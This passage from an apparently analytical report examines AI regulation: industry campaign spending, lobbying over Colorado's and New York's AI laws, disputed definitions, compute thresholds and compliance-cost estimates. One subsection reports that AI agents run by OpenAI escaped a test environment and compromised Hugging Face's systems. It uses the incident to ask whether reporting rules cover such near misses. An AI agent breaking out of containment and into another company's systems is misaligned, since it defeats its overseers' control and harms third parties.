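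Leading the Future eventually spent about $8 million against Bores. Groups that favour stricter rules, including the Anthropic-backed Public First Action, spent $19 million supporting him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a lower combined total of $21.3 million, but counts only the two main networks. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026. Lasher led by 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (Washington Examiner, 2026). In his concession speech, Bores said that powerful people had "wanted to make me an example", according to *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* (NOTUS).

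The result was an ambiguous warning to other legislators. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and told both AI companies that he would not take direction from them. He had been expected to win, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support him. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigned for frontier AI laws, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began. Calvin credited the backlash with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of winning, though the $19 million spent in Bores's favor must have helped too. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate primary the same day after attacking AI money in his campaign and defying White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill.

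The industry's election spending was little more successful in November. Sledge found that by late October the AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans they backed lost. AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million on the 2026 elections, and White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. About $170 million of the total came from the cryptocurrency side, so this result is weaker evidence about AI spending. White also explains why these groups can advertise high success rates. Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races, but its candidate had been the favourite in most of them.

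Culpepper's theory would predict this weakness. In a March poll, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but in another survey AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance. An industry in that position gains little from drawing attention to itself. Attack advertisements make the subject more prominent and help the target raise money, whereas the public may never hear about a request to change a definition or a date.

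The threat of an $8 million campaign against them could still deter legislators from sponsoring AI bills, even if such campaigns don't win elections. That effect is hard to observe because it would consist of bills that nobody introduces. In New York, however, the other sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, introduced a stricter bill four months after Bores lost.

### Separating pressure from conviction

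Rodriguez told a Senate committee in May 2026 that his original act could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies were spending. He wrote both the old act and the weaker new one, so he had reason to blame forces beyond his control. He also told Colorado Newsline that the new bill responded to the Trump administration's different approach to AI. Other pressures had nothing to do with AI lobbying. A month before the session ended, legislators received a troubling report on the state's economy and a letter from businesses warning of decline, and they faced a $1.5 billion budget shortfall. The state Chamber of Commerce defeated 13 of the 15 bills it opposed that year, according to Axios' *Biz lobby claims major victories in legislative session* (2026). If business was winning on most subjects, a general shift in its favor may explain the AI rewrite just as well as a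 campaign against the act would.

Companies can also exert pressure by leaving. The software company Palantir moved out of Colorado, and TSS Colorado attributes the move to the 2024 act. Legislators may fear that other employers will follow, even if no lobbyist raises the possibility. Lobbyists can exaggerate this risk, and legislators have no easy way to check their claims.

Polis seems to have needed little persuading. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) points out that he made his fortune in internet businesses, vetoed a bill on AI rent-setting software in 2025, and supported a proposed federal ban on state AI regulation. He also stated his objections to the AI act on the day he signed it. The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying often works as a subsidy, giving politicians the drafts, facts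 and staff time to pursue what they already want. On that view, lobbying can matter even when a governor sincerely agrees with industry. Polis wanted a different law from the start, but he needed votes and a text, and a working group that the Chamber had recommended supplied the text.

Hochul's motives are harder to judge. Sources told Lapowsky that her proposed rewrite went beyond what Tech:NYC, the local industry association, had sought. In the negotiations, Tech:NYC had even preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. This counts against the idea that she simply adopted the local lobby's demands, but it doesn't rule out pressure from national companies, which had been urging her to follow California. Bores, who supported the bill, had also recently held a fundraiser that brought her campaign $250,000, nearly as much as American Innovators Network had spent opposing AI regulation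 in the state. Hochul also amends many bills that have nothing to do with technology, so she might well have rewritten this one without any campaign against it.

Studying only laws that passed distorts any comparison of industry's success before and after enactment, because it leaves out the bills industry stopped. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all lobbied against California's SB 1047, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025), and the governor vetoed it. Because SB 1047 never became law, it does not appear in any list of weakened laws. Leaving out such bills makes industry seem weaker before enactment than it is, and makes its later victories look more like the result of timing.

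Better evidence would come from comparing what officials wanted before they heard from lobbyists with what they did afterwards. Dated drafts, emails and meeting calendars could show whether a change first appeared in a company's proposal or in the governor's own notes. A change that contradicts an official's earlier position and copies a lobbyist's wording would be strong evidence of influence. If the official had asked for a change before any meeting, that would suggest they made it out of conviction, even if companies welcomed it. Comparing governors with similar views who faced different amounts of pressure would also help, although there are still too few AI laws to do this well.

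By these standards, the clearest case of influence is the collapse of the August 2025 deal in Colorado. The deal failed because a few large companies objected, even though business users, unions and consumer groups had agreed to it. But Dolven said it also failed because Rodriguez had discovered that he did not fully understand how state agencies used AI, which made him more willing to wait.

Researchers will soon be able to test companies' influence more carefully in Colorado. Once the attorney general's office adopts the final rules, they could apply the Yackees' method to the successive drafts and check whose requests the office accepted. If the office reversed its position on points where only companies had asked for the change, that would be better evidence of influence than a count of lobbyists.

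## Definitions that are hard to apply

Much of the lobbying over Colorado's AI act was about what a few words meant. A company that can't tell whether a law covers it has a fair complaint, which legislators can accept more easily than an objection to the law's purpose. If the regulator can't tell either, pressure to reopen the law grows. Companies usually propose to fix an unclear term by narrowing it, so that fewer of them have to ask whether they are covered. A broad definition, such as "any employer that uses software to score job applicants", can be just as clear, but employers have no reason to suggest it.

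### Vague, too broad or out of date

A definition is vague if people who know all the facts still disagree about whether it applies. Under New York's original RAISE bill, a developer and the attorney general could have agreed on every test result and still disagreed about whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk". A definition is too broad if it clearly covers cases that have little to do with the harm the law is meant to prevent, such as spell-checkers in a law on hiring algorithms. A definition goes out of date when the technology changes but its words or numbers stay the same.

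Vague, overly broad and outdated definitions need different remedies. An agency can clarify a vague term by publishing worked examples, without narrowing the law. Legislators can exempt harmless cases from a definition that is too broad, and can replace a number that has gone out of date. A company that complains a term is vague but asks legislators to remove the duty attached to it, rather than clarify the term, probably objects to the duty itself.

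Real vagueness is costly, though. CCIA's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), a letter from a trade group for technology and communications firms, says that when firms have to guess what the law requires, cautious ones spend money on compliance they don't owe, and others misread the law in good faith and risk penalties.

### Colorado's disputed terms

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a high-risk AI system as one that makes a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan, or is a "substantial factor" in making it. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. A tool that changed one decision in a thousand might have met that test. The definition was more broad than vague, but it also left room for argument because most readers would take a substantial factor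 to mean an important one.

"Algorithmic discrimination" meant any condition in which the use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" on the basis of race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. Selection tools often favour one group over another to some degree, and in US employment law such a difference can be lawful if the employer shows that the tool measures something the job requires. A company could therefore measure the difference exactly and still not know whether it was unlawful until a court ruled.

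The state's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force had 26 members and met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. Its *Report and Recommendations* (2025) sorted the disputes over definitions by how hard they would be to settle. Members thought they could agree on a more specific definition of "consequential decision" with more time. Agreement on "algorithmic discrimination" would probably depend on what companies had to do to prevent it. Members firmly disagreed on "substantial factor" and made no substantive recommendation.

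This ranking suggests that the wording was not the main obstacle. The definition of "substantial factor" determined how many companies the law covered, so any change to it would have helped some parties and hurt others. Companies would also have worried much less about a broad definition of discrimination if the act had only required them to publish a notice.

Industry groups and the ACLU of Colorado both criticized the definitions. *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024), a slide presentation on behalf of the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce, proposed to "tailor and clarify" the act's scope by changing all four of these definitions. It also proposed to clarify or limit the attorney general's power to write rules, although rules were the quickest way to explain what the terms meant. In its presentation *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024),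 the ACLU objected instead to "loopholes", highlighting the exemptions for systems intended to perform a "narrow procedural task" and for some systems that detect patterns in past decisions.

The replacement act, SB 26-189, dropped the terms "high-risk AI system" and "algorithmic discrimination". It covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The Colorado General Assembly defined this to mean that the technology's output must affect the outcome and be more than a de minimis, or trivial, factor. The phrase was already in the draft that the Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026) had negotiated in private. Dropping "algorithmic discrimination" ended the argument over its meaning only because the act also dropped the duty to prevent it.

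Companies soon made the same complaint about the new term. Two months after the governor signed the act, CCIA told the attorney general that many firms could not be sure whether it covered them. Some of its examples were good. The act refers to outputs that affect a decision by "constraining" it. A program that forecasts a need for 40 workers on a shift, for example, constrains who gets work without assessing anyone. But CCIA also wanted a presumption that general-purpose tools fall outside the act whenever a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person consults the tool's output. That would exempt many uses that do affect decisions.

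In August 2026 the attorney general's office offered two possible readings of "de minimis factor" in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under the first, it is a factor with only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact. Under the second, it is any factor that is "not a substantial factor", and an AI output may qualify as de minimis if other information played a significantly larger role. The second reading uses the repealed act's phrase "substantial factor" but gives it a much narrower meaning. In 2024 the phrase covered anything capable of altering the outcome, whereas under the new reading an output could alter the outcome and still not count. Crenshaw welcomed the office's choice of the second reading for its October draft. If the final rules keep it, they will arguably set a higher threshold for coverage than the current statute does, without a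 vote by the legislature.

Both proposals presume that a score or ranking influenced a decision if the decision matched it and the decision-maker had either seen it or used it to screen information. Crenshaw objected that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. That can happen, but the company can rebut the presumption and, unlike a rejected applicant, has the records that would show how the reviewer decided. EPIC argued in October that many of the draft rules would still let companies avoid responsibility.

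California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day as Colorado's act, have a clearer threshold. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they apply only if a business uses an automated system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A business can avoid the rules by giving the decision to someone who understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to reject it. This may improve decisions if the reviewer does the job properly, but it also gives businesses a reason to appoint reviewers who approve nearly everything.

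### One hiring tool under both acts

Suppose a Denver employer with 200 staff receives 400 applications, half from men and half from women. It buys a tool that scores each applicant, and a recruiter looks only at the 40 highest scorers, 24 men and 16 women.

The 2024 act would clearly have covered this tool. The yearly impact assessment would have shown that 12% of the men and 8% of the women passed, so the women's rate was two-thirds of the men's. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination. The employer would still have had to work out whether the score measured something the job required.

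The 2026 act covers the tool too, because the score determines which 360 people nobody considers. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) advises employers to expect the act to cover any tool that ranks or scores people, whichever reading the attorney general adopts. Under this act, however, the employer does not have to calculate the ratio.

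The acts differ more when the recruiter relies on the tool less.

| How the recruiter uses the tool | 2024 act | 2026 act, under the October draft rules |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only at the 40 highest scores | Covered | Covered |
| Reads all 400 applications with the scores alongside | Covered, if the score helps and could change the result | Presumed covered where the decision matches the score, but the employer can rebut this |
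| Has the tool summarise applications without scoring anyone | Probably covered, if the summary is a basis for the decision | Not covered, if the tool does nothing else |

In the middle row, the new act may or may not cover the same software, depending on how carefully the recruiter reads the application. The distinction is sensible in principle, since the score matters less to a recruiter who has studied the application, but it is hard to apply from outside. An applicant can't see how the recruiter worked, and the attorney general would have to investigate to find out. The last row shows a clearer benefit of the rewrite. A tool that only shortens documents may still leave out something important, but few people would have expected an act on high-risk AI to cover it.

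### How New York City narrowed a law by rule

New York City's Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, shows how much an agency can change a law by defining a phrase. The law bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and notify candidates. An auditor of the Denver tool would have had to calculate the two-thirds ratio, and the employer would have had to publish it.

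The law was due to apply from 1 January 2023, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection postponed enforcement to April and then to 5 July while it finished its rules. The law covered tools whose output serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The department's rule listed only three ways of meeting that test: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement.

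The rule would cover the Denver employer if it never looked at the 360 people with lower scores, but not if the recruiter read every application and gave the score the same weight as experience and education. Yet a factor that counts for a third of a decision substantially assists it in any ordinary sense. The department had made a vague phrase more precise in a way that excluded many of the tools the phrase could have covered.

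For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The others had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the rule didn't cover how they used them. Employers don't have to announce that decision, so an outsider can't tell an exempt company from one ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance".

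The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints about these tools. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and operators misrouted three-quarters of them. Poor enforcement therefore explains part of the law's weakness. The narrow rule made enforcement harder, because the department had to find out how much weight an employer gave a score before it could tell whether the law applied.

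### What a compute threshold catches and misses

Frontier-risk laws avoid much of this uncertainty by using numerical thresholds for training compute. California and New York cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

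A developer can estimate the training computation of most language models as six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, times the number of tokens in its training data. A token is roughly a short word or part of a word. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. In the comparison below, the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 3 are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

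| Model | Training operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the states' 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | about 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI, 2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and in January 2025 R1 matched one of OpenAI's best models on several mathematics and programming tests. So a model close to the frontier had used about a thirtieth of the computation that would bring it under the California and New York laws.

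This gap tends to widen because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that needed 10^26 operations to train a model in September 2025, when California enacted SB 53, would need only 10^25 for an equally capable one by the end of 2027, about 27 months later. The study's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the same fall could take about 17 to 47 months. The estimate is based on models released up to 2023, and the current rate may be quite different.

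Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training, and this computation does not count towards the threshold. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that using ten to a hundred times more computation on each answer could make up for a tenfold cut in training computation. Leicht argues in the July 2025 essay *A Moving Target* that this change made the EU's thresholds outdated. In Leicht's account, EU lawmakers first aimed the AI Act at finished applications, then added rules for general-purpose models, and found each time that the technology had moved on. Leicht also thought California's vetoed SB 1047 would not have reliably identified the most advanced models.

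Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, defend compute as a first filter. They point out that among models using the same amount of computation to answer, those trained with more computation tend to perform better. Training computation is also hard to disguise, and most developers will know whether they are above the threshold. These points support using compute to compare models of the same period, but not keeping the same threshold for years. Weil and colleagues expect any threshold to become obsolete.

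A fixed compute threshold can also become too broad. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models with more than 10^26 operations, and some of those models will no longer be near the frontier. The threshold could then cover fairly harmless models and still miss a smaller, more dangerous one.

### Revenue and harm

The heaviest duties in California and New York apply only to frontier developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This clearly covers Google, Meta and OpenAI. It would not have covered Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 but had no product to sell. If such a company trained a model above the compute threshold, it would have only the lighter duties.

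Revenue indicates who can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model might be. Using the previous year's revenue also delays coverage of companies that grow quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company's annualised revenue grew from about $100 million to about $1 billion during 2024. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, the company took in roughly $390 million that year, which would have kept it below the threshold throughout 2025, even though its models were already among the most capable.

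The harm threshold determines which risks a company must plan for. In New York it is now more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people and severely injured about fifty, some of whom later died. A comparable attack would narrowly exceed this threshold, but would have fallen short of the 100 deaths or serious injuries in the original bill. Twenty separate attacks that each killed five people would not count under either version unless they formed a single incident.

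A definition can be hard to apply even when it sets a precise numerical threshold. Companies have to judge in advance whether an incident of that size is foreseeable, and two competent teams could easily disagree. It may also be unclear which losses count as property damage. If a cyberattack closes hospitals for a week, most of the loss may come from cancelled treatment and lost income, with little damage to equipment.

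### An incident the EU's definition may miss

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI left a test environment and compromised Hugging Face. New York's final law might not have required a report of the incident, and the EU's definition may not cover it either.

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, which it defines as those that lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Nobody was hurt in the July incident. Even if Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure, a disruption that engineers can reverse is not enough. The incident could still qualify if the agents exposed personal data in breach of EU privacy law, or if a regulator treated the damage to the company's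 systems as serious harm to property. But the fact that matters most for safety, that AI agents got out of a test and into another company's systems, does not meet the definition by itself.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer, because it calls for developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. OpenAI signed the code, but signing is voluntary, and a code can't widen the definition in the act. A developer could therefore argue that it had no legal duty to report such an event. If the agents ran on a model it had never released, the developer could also argue that the act's duties didn't apply, because they fall on companies that place models on the EU market.

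Legislators had reasons to define incidents by the harm done. If developers had to report every unexpected action by a model in a test, regulators might receive thousands of trivial reports. But an industry learns more from near misses if companies report them, as airlines do. The agents' escape was a near miss, which is the kind of event a definition based on harm handles least well.

### Can agencies refine an imperfect line?

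All law relies on imperfect dividing lines. Weil and colleagues compare AI thresholds to a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which nobody can prove is better than 66. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". Courts have also applied broad standards such as reasonable care to doctors, drivers and builders for generations, and the meaning of those standards became clearer as they decided cases. On this view, a definition that is hard to apply is a reason to start applying the law, so that cases can clarify it.

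This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to repeal a law because its terms are unclear, but it gives less assurance that those terms will be clarified well. Courts can clarify a standard only if someone brings a case, and Colorado's 2024 act never reached that point. Agencies can act sooner, but those in New York City and Colorado have so far chosen the narrower plausible readings. Thresholds also need regular updating, and Weil and colleagues note that the final version of SB 1047 allowed little beyond adjustments for inflation. They acknowledge that legislators worry about agencies extending a law too far and that state agencies may lack the expertise to revise a definition well.

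Colorado's choices are the best evidence that unclear terms alone did not lead it to replace its 2024 act. That act let the attorney general write implementing rules but did not require any. In 2026, legislators required the attorney general to write rules on some of the new act's duties and allowed the office to explain "materially influence" through presumptions and examples. They could have done the same for "substantial factor" two years earlier and kept the duty of care.

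## Claims about the cost of compliance

An unclear definition also makes a law's cost hard to predict. In 2024, Colorado's courts estimated that the state's AI act would cost them $673,957 in its first year and require 7.6 full-time staff, mostly in the probation service, but the legislature's analysts budgeted nothing. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) explains that the courts took the act to cover any work that a computer completes without a human, while the analysts read the definition more narrowly.

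Cost claims have the most influence before a law applies, because only forecasts are available. Officials have to ask companies what compliance would cost, and those companies gain if a high estimate leads to a weaker law. The benefits are prevented harms, which are much harder to price. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) acknowledged that there were "no reliable calculations" of what the AI Act cost businesses, since most of it did not yet apply. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) could not find enough information to put a monetary value on the consumer benefits of its rules on automated decisions. Legislators therefore often have a monetary estimate of the costs but only a description of the benefits. If they respond by postponing the law, as Colorado and the EU did, the forecasts go untested for longer.

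### The €31 billion estimate for the EU AI Act

Three months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. Benjamin Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which Tech Monitor describes as part of a pro-industry American think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) told readers to check who sits on such think tanks' boards before trusting their reports, but the arithmetic behind Mueller's estimate is a better reason to doubt it.

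Mueller took the main figure from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had carried out with two partners for the Commission. CEPS had estimated that compliance would add 17% to the cost of a high-risk AI system if its maker did none of the required work already. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021) says that Mueller probably applied the 17% to all AI investment. If so, Mueller's €31 billion implies investment of about €182 billion. CEPS assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, which would cut the cost to about €3.1 billion. The true figure would be lower still, because many companies already do some of what the act requires, such as checking that their systems are accurate.

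Mueller had defended the figure about three weeks before CEPS published this criticism. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller argued that the debate depended on how much AI would count as high-risk, and said the figure included the cost of a quality management system. Commission staff said they had left this cost out because most companies making AI already have such a system. That may be true of most, but CEPS put the cost of a new system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. That would be a serious expense for a small company without one. The Center for Data Innovation later complained that its critics ignored costs and tried to discredit anyone who raised them, which is unfair to CEPS.

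The Commission's own 2021 estimate was €200 million to €600 million a year, including the cost of verifying systems. Mueller's average of €6.2 billion a year was at least ten times as much. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, by Haataja and Bryson, criticised the Commission's analysis and commented on Mueller's. All these estimates were for the 2021 proposal, before legislators added further duties.

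People still cited the €31 billion figure after the argument about it had ended. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* used it in the headline, although the article cites an estimate of €3.3 billion a year from DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association. Mueller had expected the cost to exceed €10 billion a year by 2025.

### What the Commission expected the Omnibus to save

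When the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, it announced savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 (*Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow*, 2025). That figure covers the whole package, including changes to data and privacy law. For the AI Act alone, the staff document puts the savings at €297 million to €433 million a year.

| Proposed change to the AI Act | Calculation | Saving per year |
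|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Start high-risk duties only when standards are ready | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Move supervision of some systems to the EU's AI Office | 62 fewer officials | €3.7 million |
| Simplify documents for mid-sized companies | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
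| End registration of systems that companies consider exempt | 1,485 companies × €100 | €0.15 million |

More than half of the total comes from the first row, which uses a €1,000 figure that the officials assumed themselves. Parliament and the Council then softened the duty in that row instead of ending it, so companies will probably save less than the Commission forecast.

The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had volunteered to comply early. The survey received 44 responses, but judging by the percentages, only 15 or 30 companies seem to have answered this question. Of those, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80% without standards, 13% expected a rise of 50 to 80%, 27% expected 20 to 50%, and the rest gave no figure. The average is 34% if the companies that gave no figure count as expecting no increase, and about 57% if they are left out. The Commission may therefore have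 underestimated what the delay would save, although it multiplied the percentage by a 2021 figure that it called a maximum.

Ending registration would have saved only about €100 per company, and Parliament and the Council kept a lighter version of the requirement. The document concludes that the delay is proportionate without putting a monetary value on the protection people would lose during it.

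### Colorado's official estimates

Colorado's fiscal notes estimate what a bill will cost the government, and the notes for the two AI acts give no figure for the cost to businesses. Critics often gave no figure either. Governing's *Why Colorado's Rethinking Its Burdensome AI Regulations* (2025), an opinion piece by an analyst at a research group that favours light regulation, warned of "endless paperwork" without estimating the hours. Before the August 2025 delay, Governor Jared Polis was worried about high costs to the state, local governments and businesses, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025).

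Polis had some reason to worry about costs to public bodies. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026) explains that in 2024 the analysts had forecast no cost because they assumed the act would not apply to any existing state computer system, since most of these followed rules that people had programmed. Suppliers then built generative AI into ordinary office software, and the state's technology office had to catalogue those products and assess their risks. The forecast was therefore too low, although the note does not say by how much. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008* (2025) records that the courts had also received part-time staff to deal with changes in AI law. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318* (2025) predicted more work for local governments that use AI in important decisions but did not estimate how much.

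The analysts estimated a single cost of $120,596 for the replacement act, nearly all of it to pay a lawyer to write the rules. They expected the attorney general to enforce the act with existing staff. This keeps the estimate low, but without extra money for investigations, the office may not carry out many.

### How California's estimate fell

California produced the most detailed official estimate. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules require some businesses to audit their cybersecurity, assess risks to privacy, tell people when an automated system will make an important decision about them, and let them opt out, with exceptions. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), from California State University, Sacramento, and a Berkeley economics consultancy, estimated the rules' costs on the agency's behalf.

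| Official forecast | First draft, 2024 | Final rules, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the first year | $3.5 billion | About $1.2 billion |
| Cost over ten years | $10 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Benefits over ten years | $186 billion | $282 billion |
| Largest fall in jobs | 126,000 in 2030 | 92,000 in 2028 |
| Later rise in jobs | 241,000 in 2036 | 358,000 in 2037 |

In the original draft, cybersecurity audits accounted for $2 billion of the first-year cost and automated decisions for $835 million. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, explains how the economists calculated the $835 million. They assumed that a programmer would need 240 to 360 hours per business at $91.14 an hour, or about $22,000 to $33,000. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law used automated decision systems, so they averaged the results for a quarter,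 half and all of them.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reasonably objected that such an average is not a best guess and that small firms might have to hire consultants at higher rates. But his ten-year total for this part of the rules, $18 billion to $28 billion, appears to be ten times too high. The official figures are $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year, which add up to $2 billion to $3 billion.

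The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) used the official forecast in its campaign against the rules. Its *California Privacy Protection Agency’s Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation* attributes "$14 billion in business costs and more than 100,000 job losses" to the agency's own estimates, but the same forecast projected that jobs would eventually rise by 241,000. In a critique that CalChamber released, Capitol Matrix Consulting (2024) argued that the cost estimates were too low, partly because they left out how consumers and businesses would react to the rules.

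In May 2025 the agency narrowed the draft. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) puts the earlier version's first-year cost at more than $3.4 billion, and the National Law Review (2025) reports that the changes cut that by about $2.25 billion, or 64%. IAPP reports that the ten-year cost fell by about half. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited the new figure of $1.2 billion and still argued that the costs outweighed the benefits.

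The savings came largely from requiring less. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* shows that the agency dropped duties on profiling for behavioural advertising and on the use of personal data to train automated systems. Businesses that rely on certain exceptions to the opt-out no longer have to show that they evaluated their system for discrimination, though the system still must not discriminate unlawfully. The agency also limited the rules to decisions made without human involvement. EPIC (2025) objected that this definition left out many harmful uses, and supporters of stronger rules told LAist that employers could escape the rules by claiming that a tool only advises a person.

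The estimate leaves out these losses because the only benefit the agency measured was a reduction in cybercrime. The forecast benefits are also no more reliable than the costs. In an early version, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) assumed that the rules would cut some cybercrimes by 10%. The forecast benefits rose by about half while the agency was weakening the rules. The second forecast covers a period one year later, and the total depends heavily on the final years, because the agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* shows the yearly benefit growing from $1 billion in 2028 to $111 billion in 2037. The California Department of Finance (2024) broadly accepted the original method but asked why privacy rules should raise investment in the state by nearly 36% by 2036.

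### How accurate past forecasts were

Economists have compared predicted and actual costs mainly for environmental and workplace-safety rules. The best-known comparison is *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000). Its 1999 working-paper version found that forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 of 25 US rules and too low for 6.

This research only partly supports the claim that regulation turns out cheaper than expected, though people often cite it as proof. Total costs were often lower because a rule cut pollution by less than officials had predicted, so its benefits probably fell short as well. For each unit of pollution or risk removed, the two main federal agencies underestimated costs about as often as they overestimated them. Cost forecasts were consistently too high only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable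 permits. Companies also found cheaper methods that nobody had foreseen.

Regulators' forecasts of benefits can also be wrong. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes later reviews by Resources for the Future, where Harrington and colleagues worked. The reviews found that, of 22 rules or requirements, regulators had overestimated the benefits of ten by at least 25% and underestimated those of six.

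Paperwork is a closer comparison for AI laws. According to Rinehart, a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Digital rules can also be costly in practice. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, said the EU's privacy law raised European companies' data costs by 20% relative to their American counterparts.

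This evidence supports lowering cost forecasts somewhat, but not assuming that compliance will be cheap. It also covers only rules that took effect. Colorado's 2024 act did not, so nobody can check the predictions about its cost.

### What a frontier law might cost a developer

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) gives one of the few compliance-cost estimates for a frontier-risk law. Rinehart asked several AI models to read the RAISE Act, which was still in committee, and estimate how many hours a developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The method is crude, and the version of the bill Rinehart describes required outside audits, which the final law does not.

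The calculation below applies those hours to a developer that has $500 million in revenue, just enough for New York's heavier tier, and does one $100 million training run a year. The low hourly rate is the wage California's economists used for lawyers, and the high rate is the one Rinehart gives for contract software engineers.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
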